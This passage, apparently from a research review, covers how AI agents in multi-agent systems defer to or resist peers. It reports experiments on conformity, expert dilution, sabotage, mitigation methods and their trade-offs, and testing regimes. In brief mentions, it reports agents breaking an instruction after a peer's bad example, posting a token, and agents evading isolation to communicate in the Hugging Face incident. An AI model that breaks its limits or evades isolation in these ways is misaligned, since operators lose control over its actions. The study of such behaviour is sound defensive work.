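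The peers were also unusually hostile, since they invented evidence on purpose. The results therefore apply to an attack, or to a case where all the peers happen to share an error.

In two small experiments by Huang and colleagues, the peers had misleading evidence but had not been told to mislead. In the first, seven agents judged a false news story by how popular it was and how authoritative its sources looked, while three checked it against specialist sources. A summarising agent read all their judgements over five rounds and declared the story true in six of ten runs.

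In the second, a moderator had to choose a fix for an overheating phone. Seven analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, and three engineers had found a software fault that a patch would repair. The moderator's instructions made it favour the patch at first, but it chose to slow the processor in all four runs. When the researchers used seven engineers and three analysts and made the moderator start with the wrong fix, it switched to the patch in three of four runs. It tended to follow the larger group whether that group was right or wrong.

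### Teams that dilute their expert

Agents can also defer too little. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on tasks from research on human groups. In two of the tasks, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. One agent, the expert, received the official ranking and the reasons for it. The team discussed the items for four rounds, and the researchers then measured how far its ranking was from the official one. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's error when working alone.

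| Task | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Lost at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert made no clear difference, since the changes were smaller than the margins of error, but earlier research found that human groups reliably match their expert once they know who it is. Larger teams of agents did worse relative to their expert than smaller teams did.

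In the transcripts, the agents seemed to treat the ranking as something to negotiate. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent praised the expert's points and then proposed a position in the middle. On the Moon task, teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose other members yielded more had smaller errors (−0.44). These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors, because teams that disagree more at the start have more to compromise about.

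The agents in these tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams of stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In these teams, the expert was the model best placed to answer each question.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Always choosing the right expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
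| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the loss was about 24% for a team that knew who the expert was. The paper's summary gives a loss of up to 41.1% for such teams, but that figure compares the third and last columns for this benchmark, so it applies to a team that did not know. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, although some of these differences could be due to chance because each benchmark had only 100 questions.

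Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than identifying it. The results on the ranking tasks fit that conclusion. But on GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the last column, so identifying the expert was a large part of the problem there.

Compromise also makes a team harder to sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. An agent that gives every colleague a little weight ignores most of a saboteur's advice, though it also loses much of an expert's knowledge.

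The agents adopted a supposed expert's advice on treatment plans completely, which seems to be the opposite behaviour. The form of the task may partly explain this, since an agent can compromise on a ranking but not on a choice between plan A and plan B.

### When deference is reasonable

Philosophers disagree about how far people should defer to experts. Pappu and colleagues draw on the preemption thesis, associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Under this thesis, people who recognise a genuine expert should replace their own judgement with the expert's, rather than treat the expert's judgement as one more piece of evidence.

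In practice, weighing the evidence properly often leads to the same result. Take a question with two options, on which an expert is right 90% of the time and three other agents are each right 60% of the time. If the three agree with one another against the expert, and all four err independently, the odds in favour of the expert's answer are

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.6/0.4)^3} = \frac{9}{3.375} \approx 2.7$$

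The expert still has about a 73% chance of being right. It would take six such dissenters to make the other answer more likely. The agents in the ranking tasks were therefore right to treat the expert's view as evidence, but they gave it too little weight.

The calculation depends on the 90%, and an agent needs a reason to believe that number. The expert in the ranking tasks had the official answer, so deferring to it was right. The senior clinician's authority came only from a description in a prompt, and the guideline analysis contradicted the clinician. A record of correct answers on similar questions would be better grounds for deference than a title, as would access to something the other agents lack, such as the original report or a test result.

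Agreement among peers is good evidence only if they are honest as well as independent, and a model may not be able to tell this from their replies. Their honesty and independence depend on who runs them and who can write to them, and the system's designers usually know more about this than the model does.

The amount of work checking takes also matters. A decision-maker that can solve the problem itself has less need to defer than the second drone, which had no map. But if every agent repeats all the previous agent's work, the system loses much of the efficiency that justified dividing the task. Huang and colleagues similarly note that showing every agent in the advertising chain all the earlier documents could reduce distortion but would use far more text.

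### Who answers for the result

A user who sees only the final agent will naturally blame it for a wrong answer. Ko and colleagues write that this agent has a significant responsibility to remain objective because the user relies on its judgement. Their statement describes how the agent should behave, but does not settle which person or organisation is accountable for a failure.

The treatment plans show why an investigation of an error should look beyond the last agent. The summariser issued the wrong plan, but the advice came from the senior clinician, and the auditor let it through while performing the narrow checks it had been given. A description that the designers put into two prompts made the difference between ten correct plans and ten wrong ones. The designers also chose what each agent could see and limited the auditor's task, so they had more control over the outcome than any single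 agent's output suggests.

If one organisation runs all the agents, it can answer for the whole system. Reid and colleagues analyse this case and still warn that gaps in oversight can open up between agents when people delegate decisions to a network. Even if every agent has someone in charge of it, nobody may be overseeing what passes between them. The problem is harder when the agents have different owners. The owners of the advertising designer and the product manager could each truthfully say that their agent had worked faithfully from the text it received.

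The final answer seldom helps a user trace an error. In their main experiments, Ko and colleagues told the decision-maker not to explain its choice, so a user would have seen only the answer. An explanation might not have been enough either, since models often don't mention that they changed an answer because of their peers. To find where an error entered, an investigator needs a record of what each agent received and passed on, and only the system's operators can keep one.

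## Ways to limit harmful influence, and their costs

Researchers have tried to reduce conformity by changing a model's instructions, its training or the system around it. They have often judged success by how rarely a model follows peers that are wrong, without measuring how often it accepts a correction.

### Why a lower conformity rate can be a bad result

Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. It then sees a group of peers give a unanimous answer to each question. One version of the model never changes its answers. Another keeps half of its right answers when the peers contradict them (a resistance of 50%) and accepts three-quarters of their corrections (a receptivity of 75%).

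Reliable peers are right on 90% of the questions, whether the model answered correctly or not. They contradict 6 of its 60 right answers, and the yielding model gives up 3 of these. They also correct 36 of its 40 wrong answers, and it accepts 27 of these corrections. Unreliable peers are right on only 40% of the questions. They contradict 36 right answers and offer 16 corrections, so the yielding model loses 18 right answers and gains 12.

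| Model | Right alone | Right after reliable peers | Right after unreliable peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Often yields | 60 | 84 | 54 |

The stubborn model would do better on a test that used only wrong peers, but it would miss 24 right answers when its peers were reliable. With these numbers, yielding is better when the peers are right more than half the time.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that wrong peers influence models more than right peers do. They showed four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the answers of six scripted peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were mixed and 62.9% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were mixed and only 51.5% when the peers all gave the right answer. However, the right answer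 already led in the mixed group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Using this group as the baseline makes the effect of wrong peers look larger and that of right peers look smaller. The larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested on MMLU accepted corrections much more often than they adopted errors, so neither effect is stronger in general.

### Six methods and one trade-off

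Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods on their 23 models, each against four wrong peers and four right ones. The first two methods come from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues and the next two from Weng and colleagues, while the last two are new. In each pair of numbers, the first is the change in resistance and the second the change in receptivity, both in percentage points. (The devil's advocate, which takes the place of one of the four peers, is the wrong dissenter described earlier.)

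| Method | What it changes | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One peer gives a different, wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question distillation | The model should focus on the question and the facts, and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | The model is a confident expert who should not defer to others just because they agree | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
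| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits before answering | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | The model should change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | The model should work through the question step by step before answering | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

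The first five methods require an immediate answer. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, these five and the unmodified prompt lie close to a falling straight line, which explains 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance, depending on the question set. On MMLU, each point of resistance gained comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo wrote anchored reconsideration to avoid this trade-off, but it lies near the line too. They attribute this to the model having only its own answer and the peers' assertion as evidence. In their account, an instruction can make the model favor one or the other, but the model still cannot tell a wrong group from a right one.

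The line summarizes six points, each based on one wording, and some methods offer a better trade-off than others. On MMLU, question distillation lies about two points above the line and loses much less receptivity than reflection for each point of resistance gained. Results also differ between models. On the full set of MMLU questions, the persona lowered resistance in 8 of the 23 models, and reflection lowered it in 2. Weng and colleagues had already found that one instruction had opposite effects on two models. Asking Llama 3 70B to double-check lowered its error rate in the Trust version of BenchForm from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

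Whether reflection raises accuracy depends on how often peers contradict right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. On MMLU, it saves 7.9 of every 100 right answers that peers contradict and loses 15.3 of every 100 corrections they offer. It therefore raises accuracy there only if peers contradict right answers about twice as often as they correct wrong ones. If the peers are as accurate as the model, the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, and reflection lowers accuracy on MMLU but would raise it slightly on SimpleQA. A developer should therefore find out how accurate the peers are before telling a model to resist them.

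### When reasoning improves both

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both averages on MMLU, although neither increase was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the 57 MMLU subjects into two groups. In 20 of them, such as mathematics, formal logic and accounting, a model can usually work out the answer from the question and general principles. In the other 37, such as history, law and anatomy, it mostly has to recall it.

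| Subjects | Measure | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer can be worked out | Resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% |
| | Receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Answer must be recalled | Resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| | Receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Both increases in the first group were significant. A model that works out the answer has evidence independent of its peers, which it can use to reject a wrong group or accept a right one. Hussain and Nielbo chose this division after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU but not elsewhere. They applied the criterion consistently, since a rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, but the result still needs confirmation on new questions.

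Reasoning seems to help only when the model can actually complete the derivation. Many GPQA questions can be worked out in principle, but reasoning on GPQA increased the models' resistance while reducing their receptivity. The models got most of the questions wrong when working alone, so their reasoning often ended in a wrong answer.

Qu and colleagues found a less favourable result when they asked models to reason both before and after seeing the peers' answers. This lowered harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when the peers were unanimously wrong, but the models also accepted fewer corrections. The researchers suggest that the model's initial reasoning, which stays in the conversation, keeps influencing it even when that reasoning is wrong. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, the model reasoned only once, after seeing the peers' answers. This difference in timing could explain part of the disagreement,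 as could the smaller size of Qu and colleagues' models. Qu and colleagues' result also complicates Hussain and Nielbo's advice to have an agent work out its answer before it sees its peers' answers, because an early mistake may then be harder to correct.

Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed less when they used reasoning. However, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, so it is unknown whether reasoning also makes models less receptive to correction when they are wrong.

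### Training for resistance and receptivity together

Training can also make a model harder to mislead, but this too risks going too far. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many right answers it contained or led to later in the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version of the training used only examples of resisting wrong claims, another used only examples of accepting right claims, and a third balanced the two.

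| Llama 3.1 70B | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the model only to resist influence nearly eliminated its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, partly because some of the trained copies refused to answer. Balanced training improved both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones in the two Llama models. In Mistral 7B, it raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 65.6% to 59.2%.

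This seems to conflict with Hussain and Nielbo's claim that a method needs new information to improve both measures, but training probably helped the models use information they already had. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a trained Llama 8B switched mainly when it assigned a high probability to the other answer and a low one to its own, and these probabilities were related to which answer was right. The result still needs a broader test, because the researchers built the test conversations the same way as the training data, from the same collection of trivia questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

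### Collecting answers before agents see each other

A system can also preserve independent judgement by having every agent answer before it reads the others' answers. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that agents in ordinary debates often just improved the first agent's answer without proposing their own, so it had every agent draft a solution in the first round. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did the same when they created their training conversations, because the second model otherwise usually adopted the first one's answer, even if it would have answered differently alone.

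The debate experiments support having agents draft their answers separately, since a vote on the first answers often did as well as a vote after discussion. Separate drafts require an extra answer from each agent and do not remove errors that the agents already share.

If the agents do go on to discuss their drafts, they also have to reveal their disagreements. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* presents a model in which discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold their dissent at a rate below

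$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents move toward the right answer, and $a$ is the rate at which they adopt a stated answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.3, discussion can succeed only when agents withhold less than 40% of their dissent. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion, as did turning off reasoning. Reasoning had raised $a$ and made agents less willing to reconsider a minority answer. So although reasoning can protect a single model from a wrong majority, it can also make a group less able to correct itself.

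*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes prompts that forced agents to disagree by telling them to look for errors in one another's answers, and suggests that the frequent disagreement probably lowered the quality of the discussion.

### Hiding votes and names

Hiding early votes reduces the kind of herding seen in the song experiment. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 propose answers to difficult science questions and vote on them. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time when agents could see earlier votes and the reasons for them, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. Some agents gave the existing majority as a reason for their vote.

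In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced neutral labels such as "agent1" with the models' real names. GPT-5 then voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and the share of votes that ended in a tie rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. The comparisons measured how the agents voted and did not establish that hiding votes or names makes the final answer more accurate.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, also hide which answer is the model's own, so an agent cannot favour itself or defer to a peer because of who wrote the answer. They found that agents follow peers too readily much more often than they favour themselves. But giving all answers equal weight could give a large group more influence, since the model's own answer becomes one of many. Laustsen and colleagues found that deleting Qwen 72B's own first answer made the model far easier to sway.

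Anonymity also hides useful information, such as how reliable each peer has been. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models can use a record of their peers' reliability. The models saw five earlier questions on which one peer was always right and another always wrong. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the models mostly ignored this record and had also learned to depend on their peers. When both peers were wrong, one model's maths accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, while the same model trained without peers reached 64.9%.

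Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the record and summarised how reliable each peer was, then saw the new question and answers. This raised one model's accuracy on a coding benchmark from 50.0% to 75.7% without further training. Real peers are seldom right every time or wrong every time, so their records would be a weaker guide. One proposal is to combine the two approaches by showing each peer's record on similar questions without its name or job title.

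### Mixing model families

Mixing model families helped teams in the earlier voting experiments, but the gain can be small when one member is already strong. The group that Tian and colleagues tested answered 87.4% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly. Its best member answered 85.9% correctly, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a set of story-based reasoning problems, the group scored 68.3%, slightly below its best member's 69.6%. The best model changed from one benchmark to the next, so the practical advantage of using the group was that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best.

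At least one member had the right answer on 95.5% of the GPQA questions, but the group still failed to choose it on many of them. A weak member can make this worse. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower with one speaking order than with the other. The model that spoke first was also the first to read a reply, so a strong model that went first could be misled by its weaker partner. Balanced training largely removed this effect.

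### Outside evidence and enforced permissions

Checking answers against outside evidence could avoid the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. Suppose that when an agent and its peers disagree and one side is right, a test or document identifies the right answer 90% of the time. Resistance and receptivity are then both 90%. In the 100-question example, the final score would be about 92 with reliable peers and 71 with unreliable ones, better than either the stubborn or the yielding model.

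There is little direct evidence that such checks work. Hussain and Nielbo expect retrieval and tools to improve both measures but did not test them, and Qu and colleagues recommend verification, though their experiments did not include it. The small programming test described earlier also suggested that checks help, but its result could be due to chance. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the subjects where models could reach the answer independently by reasoning. Checks also take time and can fail. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a document gives no independent support if the peers took their answer from it.

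When harmful influence leads an agent to take an action rather than give a wrong answer, the surrounding software can block the action. In Check Point's experiment, the agent was only instructed not to open the folder. If the file system had denied access, the agent could not have followed its teammates' example. Similarly, an agent cannot post a token if the software uses the token on its behalf without ever showing it to the agent. Reid and colleagues include control over agents' actions among their general principles for reducing risk, but neither experiment measured how well such limits work under peer pressure.

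The limits themselves can fail. In the Hugging Face incident, agents found a way to communicate in a system meant to isolate them. Limits also block some legitimate work, and people have to handle the exceptions. Limits cannot stop an agent from giving bad advice or doing something harmful with access it needs.

### Testing the combination that will be used

Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Testing each model alone misses how it responds to others, and results with one set of partners may not apply to another. Group size also matters, since larger populations can strengthen or even reverse a bias. In the Doubt version of BenchForm, Llama 3 70B gave up 69.9% of its right answers when all six peers agreed, but 32.6% when only three did.

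Presentation can matter as much as the choice of partners. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), agents followed their peers most when they saw the peers' reasons, and generally followed them more when the disagreeing peers were listed first. A useful test therefore keeps the prompts, message format, speaking order and memory of the real system. It must also include any defence the developers plan to use, because the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

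The following measurements would cover the main effects described so far:

| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of each agent alone | Whether there is much to gain or lose from influence |
| Resistance and receptivity, compared with a plain re-ask | Harm and benefit from peers, apart from the model's tendency to change its mind |
| Share of wrong answers that move to the peers' wrong answer | Whether different mistakes become one shared mistake |
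| Team accuracy, compared with a vote on the first answers at equal cost | Whether discussion adds anything |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | Whether agreement is a safe reason to skip a check |
| Rule violations with and without a peer's bad example | Whether influence extends to actions |

Conformity rates usually count only answers that were right at first, so they miss changes from one wrong answer to another. Qu and colleagues found that 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the option that a unanimous wrong group had chosen. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they leave more of the group agreeing on the same wrong answer.

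Developers can record agents' answers at several points to find where the influence occurs. One test of *POIROT* (2026), a method in which agents vote on which part of their system caused a failure, collected votes after each of four steps, in which the agents read their own logs, assessed themselves, saw one another's reports and questioned one another. For two of the test's three sets of cases, the researchers reran only the vote on saved sessions, so everything before it stayed the same. Such records are especially useful because agents seldom report that a peer influenced them.

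Receptivity to correction is hard to measure in an accurate model because the model makes few mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If it accepts half of the corrections, the margin of error on that rate is about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 8,000 questions, or a harder set that still resembles the real task.

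Developers cannot test every combination of models and group sizes. Laustsen and colleagues found that the target model mattered more than the peer, which suggests testing first the agents whose decisions have the most serious consequences. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulations to limited use, and increasing exposure to real consequences only as the evidence improves. A new model, a new partner or a larger group is a reason to repeat the relevant tests.
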